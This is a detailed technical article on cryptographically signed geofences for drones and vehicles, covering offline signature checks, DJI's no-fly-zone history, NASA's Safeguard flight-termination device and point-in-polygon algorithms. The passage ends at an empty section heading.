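# Signed geofences for drones and autonomous vehicles: enforcing operating-area limits without a network connection

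## What a signed geofence is and how a vehicle checks it offline

A geofence is a software boundary, with optional height and time limits, that a vehicle must not cross. Drones, ground robots, and self-driving cars all use them. A keep-in zone is an area the vehicle may not leave, such as the quarry a survey drone maps, and a keep-out zone is an area it may not enter, such as an airport or a prison. One vehicle often carries several of each. *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences*, a manual page for the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, covers circles and polygons of up to 70 points, and operators can mix keep-in and keep-out zones on one map. Keep-in zones must overlap, because the vehicle may operate only in the area they all share.

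To apply a boundary, the vehicle has to work out where it is. Outdoors it mostly relies on GPS, Galileo and similar satellite systems for its location and the time. The receiver produces a new estimate, or fix, at short intervals, and software compares each fix with the boundary. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a database holds the coordinates of restricted places, perhaps with permitted hours and heights, and the aircraft either refers to a data source during the flight or loads a recent copy before take-off.

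A signed geofence is a geofence file with a digital signature that lets a vehicle check who issued the file and whether anyone has changed it since. In an offline check, the vehicle makes a decision using stored data and its own sensors, without a network. An online check also needs an answer from a server at that moment. The server can hold the newest zones, but a drone behind a hill or a car in a tunnel may not be able to reach it. A stored file is always available, but it needs a signature because it may have passed through a laptop, a memory card and several people before reaching the vehicle.

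### Hashes, signatures and pinned keys

A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a different one. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government standard, requires that it be infeasible to find either an input that produces a chosen hash or two different inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a whole file. It doesn't protect the file by itself, because anyone who alters the file can replace the hash with a new one.

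Signatures close this gap with a pair of keys, two mathematically related strings of data. The issuer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a file, the issuer's software hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the file. The receiver hashes the file again and runs a calculation on the new hash, the signature and the public key. That calculation succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature over exactly this data. (Some methods do the hashing inside the signing step, with the same effect.)

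None of this needs a network, but the vehicle must have the right public key. NIST gives the example of a stranger who could generate a valid key pair, sign a message with it and claim that the message came from the US President. The signature would verify even though the key doesn't belong to the President.

A certificate is a small file, signed by a trusted certification authority, that ties a public key to a named owner. A vehicle that already holds the authority's public key can verify the certificate offline and then use the key inside. A simpler arrangement is a pinned key, where the issuer's own public key is stored in the vehicle beforehand. Certificates let an issuer introduce a new signing key without updating every vehicle, but the chain of certificates must still end in a key that the vehicle held from the start.

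*DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification* (Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz, 2024), a drone-identification standard, uses such a chain to let a bystander's receiver verify a drone's broadcast identity without Internet access. The receiver starts with the public keys of well-known registries, such as those of aviation authorities. It then collects signed endorsements over the air, each certifying the key one level down, until it reaches the key of the individual drone. If a key is missing and there is no connection, the standard recommends that the receiver store the message and validate it later. A vehicle approaching a boundary can't wait as a bystander can, which is a good reason to load every necessary key before departure.

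*Bootloader Secure Boot* documents an optional feature of PX4, another open-source autopilot, that uses a public key pinned in the vehicle. The bootloader, the small program that runs first after a reset, contains the key. It verifies a 64-byte signature over the flight software and starts that software only if the check succeeds. The code fits with the rest of the bootloader in 128 kilobytes, so computing resources are hardly an obstacle. Protecting the keys is harder. The public key need not be secret, but anyone who can replace it with their own can make the vehicle accept whatever they sign. PX4's example also comes with a test key whose private half is in the public source code, so if a manufacturer forgot to replace it, anyone could sign software that the vehicle would accept.

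Pinning a key also commits the vehicle to one signature method. NIST does not expect the methods in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the findings did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A key in a drone's bootloader fits that description fairly well, since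 changing it on PX4's example board requires a debug probe wired to the electronics.

### One file, from signing to flight

Take an invented case. An aviation authority permits one survey drone to fly over a quarry for one working day, and issues this file:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Corner 1 | 52.0000° N, 5.0000° E |
| Corner 2 | 52.0000° N, 5.0088° E |
| Corner 3 | 52.0036° N, 5.0088° E |
| Corner 4 | 52.0036° N, 5.0000° E |
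| Height ceiling | 60 m above the take-off point |
| Start | 9 March 2027, 08:00 UTC |
| End | 9 March 2027, 16:00 UTC |
| Version | 7 |
| Vehicle number | 4417 |
| Signature | 64 bytes, computed over every line above |

The corners enclose a keep-in zone of about 600 by 400 metres. The drone already holds the authority's pinned key. Its operator copies the file to it by cable in the office, and from then on the drone has no connections.

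The drone checks the signature first, because until it verifies, the other numbers in the file could have come from anyone. If the operator changes the longitude of corners 2 and 3 to 5.0188 to enlarge the area, the hash changes, verification fails and the drone rejects the file. It would also reject a file with one bit damaged in copying. According to NIST, a failed verification shows only that this signature does not verify for this data with this key, and permits no inference about whether the data are correct.

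This check should run once each time the software reads the fence file from storage into working memory, because the file can change after it first arrives. ArduPilot, for example, can keep large fences on an SD card, which somebody can take out and edit. PX4's signed software also has more than one verification stage. For images made of several parts, the check at upload covers only a signed table of contents, and the bootloader verifies the remaining parts later. An upload can therefore pass the signature check and the device can still refuse to start.

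The drone compares the vehicle number, 4417, with its own number only once, when it loads the permission. Without this field, any drone with the same pinned key could use a copy of the permission. A file meant for every vehicle, such as a list of airports, would not include the field.

At loading, the drone rejects a file whose end time has passed. Before take-off, it checks that the start time has arrived, and in flight it compares the clock with the 16:00 end time at every position fix, since the permission can expire in the air. The drone-identification standard has the same two fields, "Valid Not Before" and "Valid Not After", and suggests setting them about two minutes apart for signatures that a drone makes in flight, which limits how long somebody can replay a recorded broadcast. The quarry file needs eight hours because nobody will be there to send a new one.

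The drone checks the version once, when it loads the file. It keeps a record of the highest version it has accepted, say 6, and accepts version 7 because the number is higher. Without this record, the operator could go back to version 6, which may have covered a larger area and still has a valid signature. The drone must verify the signature before updating the record. Otherwise, a forged file with version number 999,999 would make it reject every genuine file that came after it.

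The drone has to repeat only the position and clock checks at every fix. A fix at 52.0018° N, 5.0044° E and a height of 45 metres is within the latitude, longitude and height limits. If a later fix gives a longitude of 5.0090° E, the drone is 0.0002 degrees, or about 14 metres, past the eastern edge. For this rectangle, the position test only compares a few numbers, but irregular outlines need more geometry.

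Doing the slow computation before take-off makes checks in flight faster. Vagal and colleagues computed their zone outlines in advance, and each test for a violation then took about 0.27 seconds on average on a drone built around a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, against 0.006 seconds in simulation. At 10 metres per second, the drone covers 2.7 metres in 0.27 seconds. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) includes an example of an onboard monitor for a four-point fence that an autonomous aircraft may not leave. This monitor also fixes its safety thresholds in advance, as constants, and recomputes the aircraft's track only when a condition on the GPS data holds. It uses the receiver's own estimate of its accuracy too, which is sensible because a fix 14 metres outside the quarry is weak evidence of a violation if the receiver may be 15 metres off.

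### What a valid signature proves

If the signature verifies, the holder of the authority's private key signed exactly these bytes. This proves the file's origin and integrity, provided the private key has stayed secret and the pinned key really is the authority's. After the flight, the operator can also show the file to an investigator, and the authority cannot easily deny having issued it.

The signature does not show that the boundary is correct. If a clerk types 5.0008 instead of 5.0088 for the two eastern corners, the fenced area shrinks to a strip about 55 metres wide, and the signature still verifies. Wiethuechter and colleagues make the same point about their own standard: "Whether the content is true is a separate question". A vehicle can catch some of these errors with a plausibility test. According to PX4's *Geofence*, the autopilot rejects any fence that excludes the home position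 and, in flight, any fence that the aircraft would immediately breach. A drone whose home position is in the middle of the quarry would reject the clerk's strip, but one that starts from the western edge would accept it.

The signature also does not establish freshness, meaning whether the stored file is still the latest the issuer has published. Suppose the authority publishes version 8 at 10:00, with a new keep-out zone around a blasting site. The drone at the quarry still holds version 7, which is authentic, in date and higher than any version the drone has seen before, but no longer current. Checking the version number only prevents a return to an older file. End dates limit the damage from an outdated file, as does revocation, the withdrawal of a file before its end date, if the vehicle receives notice of it.

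An online check can still rely on old information, and it adds a delay. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside unit to change a traffic light. The answer is useful only before the vehicle arrives, so a vehicle 100 metres away travelling at 20 metres per second leaves at most five seconds. The unit grants the request if the evidence that its own software is unaltered is valid, recent enough and processed in time. The study combined a driving simulator with timings from real hardware. When the model ignored the security timings, it admitted every combination of distance, speed and evidence age. With the measured timings, it admitted three quarters of them. All the refusals were due to old evidence, and none to a slow answer.

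That result depends on a strict rule that the evidence be no older than the time left to decide, so any late answer also counts as stale. The evidence also concerned the state of a computer, not a map of zones, but the distinction still applies to geofences. An offline check removes the wait for an answer, but its data may be hours or weeks old, while a server's could be seconds old.

Two more gaps lie outside the file. The signature covers the corners of the quarry but not the position fix that the drone compares with them, so a false satellite signal can make the drone appear to be inside the fence while it flies somewhere else. The fence also has no effect unless the autopilot acts on a breach. PX4's *GeofenceResult (UORB message)*, which defines one of the autopilot's internal messages, lists the possible actions: none, a warning, circling or hovering in place, return, landing, and termination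 of the flight. If the action is set to "none", even a correctly signed fence does not change the drone's path.

### Fail-closed and fail-open

A vehicle sometimes cannot complete the check because the file is missing, the key is wrong or the receiver has no position fix. It then either refuses to move (failing closed) or carries on (failing open). Under NIST's standard, each organisation's own policy must govern what happens after an invalid signature. MITRE lists failing open in its public catalogue of software weaknesses, and explains that designers typically choose it to keep a product working and to save on administration and support.

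Failing closed causes little trouble on the ground, as long as the issuer can still supply a valid file. PX4's bootloader, for example, responds to unsigned or altered software by waiting for a new upload over USB. But a manufacturer that loses its private key can no longer sign software for the devices that trust that key. Similarly, if an authority lost its key, the quarry drone would be grounded on 10 March with no way to receive a valid file.

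The effect of a missing file also depends on the type of zone. The quarry file grants permission, so without it the drone stays grounded, and an attacker gains nothing by deleting it. If a vehicle uses a list of keep-out zones and fails open, an attacker can remove every restriction by deleting the list, without forging anything. A vehicle that uses such a list needs an explicit rule that it will not start without a valid one.

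An aircraft in flight cannot really refuse to move, and ArduPilot uses both fail-closed and fail-open behaviour. With the fence enabled, its copters and rovers will not arm until they have a satellite fix, which is fail-closed. If a copter loses the fix in flight and its position estimate fails, the autopilot disables the fence, which is fail-open. In an autonomous mode, with no pilot steering, the copter lands instead and a rover stops where it is. Without a position, the copter's software cannot check whether its landing spot is inside the fence.

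## 2013 to 2016: no-fly lists stored in consumer drones

DJI, a Chinese company and the largest maker of civilian drones, began storing keep-out zones in its aircraft in 2013, though no regulator required it. In *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying* (Hollister, 2025), Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, explained that anybody could buy a drone in an electronics shop and be flying half an hour later, and regulators had not had time to write rules for such people. DJI compiled the list of zones itself, rather than getting it from an aviation authority, and stored it in the firmware (the software built into the aircraft). The drone compared its satellite position with the list, so the check worked offline.

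DJI's 2014 manual for the A2, a flight controller (the onboard computer that steers the aircraft), divided airports into two categories. Category A covered major international airports such as Heathrow, and category B covered smaller ones. The motors would not start within 1 km of a category B airport, and the pilot got a warning between 1 and 2 km away. Category A zones were larger. According to UAS Vision's *DJI Programmes Phantom with No-Fly Zones Around 350 Airports*, the Phantom, DJI's best-known camera drone, could not take off within 2.4 km of a category A airport, and a graduated height limit applied from there out to 8 km.

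When DJI (2014) brought the restrictions to the Phantom 2 Vision that April, Hanson (2014), in *DJI adds “No Fly Zones” to its Phantom 2 quadrotor*, warned members of the Academy of Model Aeronautics that the list of stored airports did not include all of the more than 19,000 public airports in the United States. Even if all 350 airports on the list had been American, they would have been less than 2% of that number. The distances also did not follow national law. Australia required drones to stay at least 5.5 km from airfields, so a 1 km zone covered about a thirtieth of the area that the law protected.

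The check also depended on a satellite fix. Without one, both the A2 and the Phantom 2 Vision could enter a no-fly zone, and they enforced its limits only once they had a position. The A2 could fly in a mode that did not use satellite positioning. If the fix came back while it was inside a zone, it descended, landed and stopped its motors. The Phantom 2 Vision manual (2014) describes a gentler response in the outer ring of a large airport's zone, where the drone descends to hover 15 feet below the permitted height.

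### The White House crash

On 26 January 2015 a drone, apparently a Phantom, crashed in the White House grounds. The pilot was a government employee who had reportedly been drinking, according to Kedmey (2015), *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash*. A federal notice already restricted unmanned flight around Washington, but DJI had not put the area on its list. Within days the company announced firmware 3.10 for the Phantom 2 series. In its press release, published in sUAS News as *DJI Announces Mandatory Firmware Update* (2015), DJI promised a no-fly zone with a radius of 25 km around the city centre. The company would then extend the system to over 10,000 airports and block flights across national borders.

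Crowe (2015), in *DJI Blocks Drone Flights in Washington DC After White House Crash*, reports that the update adds a list of GPS coordinates to the drone's computer and that the motors will not start inside the zone. DJI called the update mandatory, but Kedmey reported that most owners would not have to install it and that those who declined would miss only later features.

On 6 February DJI paused the update after a few reports of "unanticipated flight behavior" (Engadget, *DJI's drone safety upgrade rolled back after 'flight behavior' issues*, 2015), and The Next Web reported that the company was asking owners to go back to version 3.08. DJI (2015) released a replacement on 3 March, version 3.12, which also changed the compass calibration and the automatic landing. Owners who followed DJI's advice therefore had drones without the Washington zone for 25 days. DJI had packed the map and the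 flight software into one update, so a fault in either meant withdrawing both. An issuer that publishes zones as a separate signed file can correct the map without changing the flight software.

The security writer Bruce Schneier raised a different objection in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (2015). He compared the scheme to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on music and films, and predicted that it would fail in the same ways. In both cases, the person being restricted holds the lock. Welsh conceded ten years later that a pilot could defeat the zones by wrapping the drone's GPS in tin foil.

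### The GEO system and its zones

On 17 November 2015 DJI (2015) announced a replacement, Geospatial Environment Online, or GEO, which first reached the Phantom 3 and Inspire 1 in North America and Europe. AirMap, a Californian company, supplied the airspace data, which it collected from aviation authorities. GEO added prisons and power plants to the map. It also sent pilots temporary restrictions, for example around forest fires and stadium events, through the DJI GO phone app, but only if they were online. DJI said it was "working on an approach" for customers who flew without an internet connection.

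DJI also let users unlock some zones after verifying an account with a payment card or mobile phone number. It did not check whether the flight was legal. If police later investigated, DJI's verification partner could supply the details behind the account. The unlock therefore recorded who had accepted responsibility for the flight but, unlike a permission signed by an authority, did not show that the authority had agreed to it.

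DJI described GEO as "advisory only" in the legal sense, because it did not promise that its boundaries matched the official ones, but by default the drone would not enter many of the zones. Setting the zones took a lot of interpretation. DJI left heliports, seaplane bases and private airstrips out of the blocked zones because the US statute on model aircraft mentioned only "an airport", while a neighbouring section listed the other kinds of site by name. It blocked the zone within 15 miles of Washington outright but let users unlock the wider 30-mile area, where model aircraft clubs had long flown. A later version, GEO 2.0, replaced circles around airports with shapes based on the runways. According to Newsshooter, the strictest part is a rectangle 1.2 km wide around each runway and the flight paths at its ends.

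DJI started with three types of zone and later used five. The figures for altitude zones below come from Pilot Institute, a drone-training company.

| Zone | Example | What the drone does | How the pilot proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Controlled airspace further from an airport | Flies normally while the app may show a message | No unlock needed |
| Enhanced warning | Wildlife protection area | Flies once the pilot responds to a warning in the app | Confirms in the app |
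| Authorization | Area around an airport | Will not take off, and hovers at the edge if it arrives from outside | Live unlock or custom licence |
| Restricted | Centre of a busy airport | Same as in an authorization zone | Custom licence only |
| Altitude | Ring around a restricted zone | Stays below 60 m for the first 3.6 km, then below 150 m for another 8.4 km | Custom licence to go higher |

A drone can still end up inside a zone, for instance because its satellite fix arrived late. According to DJI's reference for app developers, the aircraft then descends by itself after a countdown, and the pilot can't control the throttle but can still steer sideways around obstacles. In a no-fly zone the descent is a forced drop, while in an altitude zone it ends at the permitted height. An alert also appears three minutes before a temporary restriction takes effect nearby.

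DJI also closed part of the gap in the 2014 drones. One alert in DJI's *class FlySafeWarningInformation* covers a drone whose GPS signal is too weak for take-off while the connected phone is inside a no-fly zone. The drone then refuses to take off. The phone serves as a second source of position, so a pilot in a no-fly zone can no longer take off just because the drone lacks a GPS fix.

### Live unlocking and the custom licence

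Live unlocking is for authorization zones. According to DJI's support guide, a pilot who tries to start the propellers gets a prompt, enters a phone number and then a code sent by text message, and declares that the flight has permission. The zone then stays unlocked for 24 hours. This check is done online, with one exception listed in the guide, the Matrice 300 with V3 firmware. On the Matrice 300 and several other professional models, according to DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample* (2024), an app can unlock an authorization zone by sending the zone's identifier to the aircraft, but restarting the drone restores the block.

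A custom licence moves the online part to an earlier time. DJI's guide and developer pages together give this sequence:

1. The operator opens an account on DJI's Fly Safe website and registers the serial number of the drone's flight controller.
2. The operator selects whole zones, or draws a circle or a polygon of three to five corners, and adds dates, a reason and proof of permission, such as a flight permit. A drawn area also needs a height.
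3. A DJI employee reviews the request and issues a licence.
4. The operator logs in to the DJI app, which downloads the licence from DJI's server.
5. The app copies the licence to the aircraft if the serial number in it matches that of the flight controller.
6. The operator switches the licence on, and the drone can then take off in the zone with no internet connection, provided it has a satellite fix.

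DJI advises downloading the licence before travelling to the site. A licence on the aircraft has no effect unless it is switched on. It may be tied to a person as well as an aircraft. In the forum thread *Support using Fly Zone unlocking certificate without logging into DJI account*, DJI's support staff told a developer that the certificate belongs to one DJI account and that the user must log in to it.

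The licence's contents are much like those of the quarry permission in the previous section. DJI's *Remote Unlocking*, a page for companies that manage drones remotely, lists a drone serial number, start and end times, and either the corners of a polygon or the centre and radius of a circle. The licence has no version number, but an online system can check whether the licences on the aircraft match those the server has approved. The sample licences on the page run from October 2023 to 1 January 2038. They are only illustrations, but a real licence of that length could keep working for 14 years on a drone that stayed offline, even if DJI had decided to withdraw it.

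The page also has a field for the file's "MD5 signature". MD5 is a hash function, and the hash arrives in the same command as the licence file's web address, so it can show that the file was damaged in transit but not who issued it. *Remote Unlocking*, the developer reference and the support guide do not mention a public-key signature, a certificate or a pinned key. DJI may sign its licences anyway, since a manufacturer has little reason to publish such details, but the documentation does not explain how a flight controller would recognise a forged one.

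### Delays and wrongly blocked flights

DJI aimed to review requests within an hour. DroneDeploy's *NFZ DJI Unlock Procedures*, written for customers who use its mapping app on DJI drones, lists a wait of up to 72 hours for restricted zones. Welsh said a person had to look at every application. He gave the example of a roof survey in controlled airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might allow the flight during a particular block of time, and the pilot could lose the job if DJI did not unlock the drone in time. The pilot needed permission from both the FAA and DJI, but only the FAA had legal authority over the airspace.

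An approved licence could still fail in the field. DroneDeploy warns that it may not activate if the firmware or the zone database is out of date, and that some models switch it off when the pilot changes the battery. On the Phantom 4 RTK, a survey drone, only one licence can be active at a time, according to Propeller's *How to Import Unlock Certificates to the Phantom 4 RTK*. DJI's troubleshooting advice includes checking the serial number for a letter O typed in place of a zero. In the quarry example, a mistake like that would ground the drone just as a forged signature would, and the operator might discover it only on site.

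Welsh told Hollister that firefighters and other first responders who went to help in a neighbouring area were spending "precious minutes or hours" on unlocking. His colleague Wayne Baker, who worked with public safety agencies, said police and fire crews sometimes ran into blocked areas daily or weekly. DJI had tried to fix this by giving agencies long-term certificates valid across a whole country, but Baker said problems remained when pilots changed area or login. A Colorado state agency published a template letter, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, which a department could use to ask DJI to release all its drones from geofencing throughout the state. Such a release avoids the delay, but it also removes the geofence on days when nobody needs an exemption.

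The delays are well documented, but the claim that they cost lives is an inference. When Hollister asked for specific cases in which a delay had harmed lifesaving work, Welsh declined to discuss individual unlocks, citing privacy, and neither he nor Baker could point to a death or injury. Their account also came as DJI was defending its decision to replace blocking with warnings, and Welsh said the burden of reviews had been "growing exponentially".

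During the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris on 15 April 2019, the fire brigade could fly two models of DJI drones over the cathedral only after DJI removed its Paris restrictions, Unmanned Airspace reported. A brigade spokesman credited the drones with helping to save the structure.

A geofence was also involved in an injury, though it was not the official cause. On 6 May 2021 a pilot was demonstrating a Matrice 300 to a sheriff's office near Young Harris, Georgia, very close to a restricted zone, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Aerossurance's *Drone Pilot Injured in US Prison Geo-fence Incident* identifies the site as the county jail's car park and quotes the investigators' account. The pilot said the drone had stopped responding, so he used its automatic return function. The drone descended to about 7 feet above the ground and hovered over a parked vehicle. He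 grabbed the landing gear and tried to remove the batteries, and a propeller struck his right hand, damaging tendons and nerves. The flight log contained two restricted-zone notifications during the return.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's decision to hold on to the drone, and that poor planning and lack of airspace awareness contributed. It noted that he could have left the return mode and landed manually, and that he should have found the zone beforehand and chosen a landing place further away. He apparently did not know about the zone, although DJI's public map would have shown it before the flight.

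## From 2015: independent geofence devices and stopping distance

DJI's zones were part of the aircraft's flight software. In 2015 a case study by Kelly Hayhurst of NASA's Langley Research Center and colleagues proposed instead that a second, much simpler computer check the boundary and end the flight if necessary, without help from the autopilot.

Crewed aircraft must meet very high standards throughout because people are on board. If a drone crashes in an empty field, only the drone is lost. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues therefore argue, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, that if something reliably keeps the drone over empty fields, most of its parts can be cheap and unproven, and only the part that keeps it there has to meet aviation standards. Engineers call this a simplex architecture, in which a simple system they can verify limits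 a complex one they can't.

Dill, Young and Hayhurst (2016) point out in *SAFEGUARD* that most geofences run on the autopilot's processor and use its data, so one hardware failure can disable both. Unmanned aircraft can also stop responding to their operators. On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, did so during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington.

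### NASA's Safeguard

Safeguard, the device the Langley group built, has its own processor, power supply and positioning unit, which combines GPS, inertial sensors and an altimeter. It needs no radio link and, in flight, takes no input from the rest of the aircraft. The designers aimed for a box of about 1 by 2 by 3 inches weighing 8 ounces.

Before the flight, the operator loads one keep-in zone, any number of keep-out zones and a few figures that describe how the aircraft moves. Safeguard starts in a "violation" state and switches to "compliant" only when it has enough evidence that the aircraft is within its limits. Until then the aircraft cannot take off.

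In flight, Safeguard repeatedly calculates ε, the greatest distance the aircraft could still travel if its motors lost power at that moment. It places a termination boundary at distance ε from the real limit and a warning boundary at ρ × ε, where the operator chooses ρ above 1. If ε is 15 metres and ρ is 1.5, the warning comes 22.5 metres from the limit and termination at 15 metres. Both distances grow as the aircraft speeds up.

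The device has a separate output for each boundary. The warning normally goes to the autopilot, which can then turn or stop the vehicle. The termination signal goes to a separate mechanism, such as a relay that cuts motor power or a parachute release, so it works even if the autopilot fails to respond to the warning.

The designers applied the aviation industry's standards for navigation databases to the zone data. These standards require evidence that the data have not changed since leaving their source, which a digital signature can provide. In NASA's later tests, the software read its settings at start-up from several files, including StayInZone.txt, StayOutZones.txt and VehicleDynamics.txt. A signature would have to cover all of them, because someone who lowered the accelerations in the vehicle file would make ε too small, and the drone could come down outside the boundary even if the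 zone files were authentic.

### Flight software that nobody can fully verify

An independent geofence matters most when the main flight software is too complicated to check. Ordinary autopilots are already hard to check, since many are open source and few follow aviation software standards. Learned controllers are harder to check because they get their steering behaviour from training, which leaves engineers no written rules to inspect, and tests cover only a sample of the situations they will meet. By 2017 the standards body ASTM was drafting a practice for safely bounding the flight of drones that contain adaptive algorithms.

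Safeguard needs the aircraft's position, height and speed, and an upper bound on how far the aircraft can travel once the power is off. It doesn't need to predict what such a controller will do, so an engineer can verify these inputs without examining how the controller works.

The limit includes one assumption about the controller, which is how hard it might accelerate towards the boundary just before the power cuts out. Safeguard applies this acceleration over a time step of 0.55 seconds, so a value of 4 m/s² adds 2.2 m/s to the speed in the calculation. If a learned controller can accelerate harder than the value loaded into Safeguard, the margin is too small.

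The device also has no effect on what happens inside the fence. Dill and colleagues say in their 2016 design paper that it does not ensure that the aircraft will perform its mission. A controller could still fly the aircraft into a person or a crane in the permitted area. NASA's published tests simulated the failure of an ordinary autopilot, so the argument that the device would also contain a learned controller is based on its design.

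### Flight tests

Young, Dill and colleagues (2017) reported the first detailed results in a second paper titled *SAFEGUARD*. They repeatedly flew an eight-rotor drone across the edge of a rectangular keep-in zone on the Langley campus. Safeguard was not connected to anything else on board, so the drone could cross the boundary and the team could compare the device's signals with the drone's actual track. They found no false alarms or missed detections.

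In another test the drone flew along a street at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres, on a route that led into a keep-out zone over a road junction. The warning made the autopilot stop and back away. The drone approached the zone twice more, more slowly each time because it had less room to build up speed, and the warnings came closer to the zone. The team then simulated an autopilot that did not respond to any command, including the warning. The drone flew on to the termination boundary, where Safeguard triggered a landing before it could enter the zone. These flights used a landing instead of a power cut to avoid damaging the aircraft.

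Tests that actually cut power to the motors came later, in preparation for a planned competition for small businesses. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights totalling 4 hours. The team built an interface box that fired a small explosive cutter through the motors' power cable. Before cutting the real cable, they flew six flights with a light in place of the cutter and two with a cutter on a dummy wire.

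Safeguard made its first real power cut when a staged runaway test went wrong. A Tarot X6 drone was meant to fly a search pattern and then head for the boundary. When its operator switched to automatic flight, it instead surged upwards, went into an emergency landing mode and drifted with the wind towards the edge of the zone. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power first, and the drone fell inside the boundary.

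It also landed further away than expected, about 6 metres beyond the distance for a simple fall without wind or air resistance. Geuther and colleagues calculated afterwards that the horizontal acceleration setting should have been 4 m/s² instead of 2. The second drone, a DJI S1000, was flying level at 4.9 m/s and about 30 metres up when Safeguard cut its power. It travelled 15 metres horizontally in the 3 seconds it took to fall. The team had put a net where they expected it to land, and according to NASA the drone was "damaged but considered potentially repairable".

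The team concluded from these two falls that the competition would need a further 10-metre buffer for wind of up to 15 knots. Two falls are a small sample, but a separate simulation that varied wind and drag gave nearly the same figure. At the first proposed site, the 50-metre square where competitors were to fly lay at least 27 metres from the boundary, so the safety margin took up more ground than the flying area.

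Safeguard also ended a flight if either of its two GPS sources failed or if they disagreed too much. ArduPilot's copters instead disable their fence when they lose their position in flight. Cutting the power is safer for people outside the zone but more dangerous for anyone underneath, so NASA's argument depends on flying over empty ground.

### Counting boundary crossings

Safeguard and every other geofence must decide whether a position is inside a polygon. Outlines more irregular than the quarry's rectangle need a general method, and *Dual perspective method for solving the point in a polygon problem* (2020) describes ray casting as one of the earliest such methods. In ray casting, the program draws a line from the drone to a point known to be outside and counts the edges it crosses. An odd count means the drone is inside, because each crossing switches between inside and outside and the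 line ends outside.

Suppose the quarry from the first section measures 600 metres from west to east and 400 metres from south to north, with a farm cutting a notch into its northern side. The notch runs from 200 to 400 metres east of the western edge and extends 200 metres south. Each line below starts 300 metres north of the southern edge and runs due east.

| Drone's distance from the western edge | Edges crossed | Result |
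|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3 (at 200, 400 and 600 m) | Inside |
| 300 m | 2 (at 400 and 600 m) | Outside, over the farm |
| 500 m | 1 (at 600 m) | Inside |

The method is simple, but it is easy to implement incorrectly. If the zone is a diamond and the drone is at its centre, a line drawn due east from the drone passes through the eastern corner, where two edges meet. A program that counts both edges gets two crossings and wrongly reports the drone as outside. Programs usually avoid this by counting an edge only if one end is above the line and the other is on or below it. Galetzka and Glauner (2012) call the test error-prone because of its many special cases, and they prove a version correct for all points and polygons, including polygons whose edges cross.

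Another method uses the winding number, the number of times the boundary goes around the drone. NASA's version places the drone at the origin of a graph and follows the boundary edge by edge. An edge that crosses one axis counts as +1 if it runs anticlockwise and −1 if clockwise, and an edge between opposite quadrants counts as +2 or −2. A square drawn anticlockwise around the drone gives a total of 4, and one off to one side gives 0, which means the drone is outside. Safeguard runs both ray casting and the winding number at every update.

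### Rounding errors and NASA's proofs

Either method can fail because a processor stores numbers with a limited number of digits, about 16 in the most common format for precise work. When a program subtracts the drone's position from a corner's and checks whether the result is above zero, a tiny rounding error can reverse the answer, so the program follows the wrong branch. Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues (2018) call this an unstable test in *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs*.

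*Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm* (Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which rounding error puts a point on the wrong side of a polygon's edge. The edge runs from (1, 1) to (3, 2), so it passes through (2, 1.5). A position at about (2.0000000000000002, 1.5) is just outside the polygon. Exact arithmetic gives a winding number of 0, meaning outside, but floating-point arithmetic gives 4, meaning inside.

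If those units are metres, the drone is over the line by much less than the width of an atom, while its position fix may be wrong by metres, so that error alone hardly matters. It is more worrying that the count for a single edge can also be wrong when the drone is well away from that edge. Moscato and colleagues report a conjecture that another edge's error always cancels this one, but they know of no proof. If the conjecture is false, the code could report that a drone far inside a keep-out zone is outside it. A buffer strip around the polygon, which NASA's code had used as a precaution until then, would not prevent this.

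Their solution replaces the test of whether the number is at least zero with two stricter tests: whether it is at least e, and whether it is below −e. Here e is a proven upper limit on the rounding error. For coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, the limit for one of these subtractions is about 0.0000000000036. If the number falls between −e and e, the program returns a warning instead of an answer, because rounding error could have changed the number's sign.

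The team generated the C code automatically and used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to prove that whenever the code gives an answer, exact arithmetic would give the same one. The algorithm is part of NASA's *PolyCARP*, an open-source package of polygon algorithms for safety-critical systems such as air traffic management.

The proof covers only polygons whose edges do not cross. It also assumes that a winding number of 0 means "outside", which the team had proved only by showing that the method agrees with another algorithm. A proof from the geometric definition would need the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed loop divides a plane into an inside and an outside and is surprisingly hard to prove. The proof does not specify how to respond to a warning, so the designer must decide. The cautious choice is to treat a warning as a violation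 if it persists, since real position fixes vary by far more than e and the next one should resolve the uncertainty.

Safeguard's own software had a weaker guarantee. Dill and colleagues proved many of its core functions correct for exact numbers, then tested the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Wherever the code and the exact version disagreed, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge. The tests are good evidence for those 100,000 cases, but the 2019 proof covers every case within its assumptions.

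### How far from the boundary a vehicle must react

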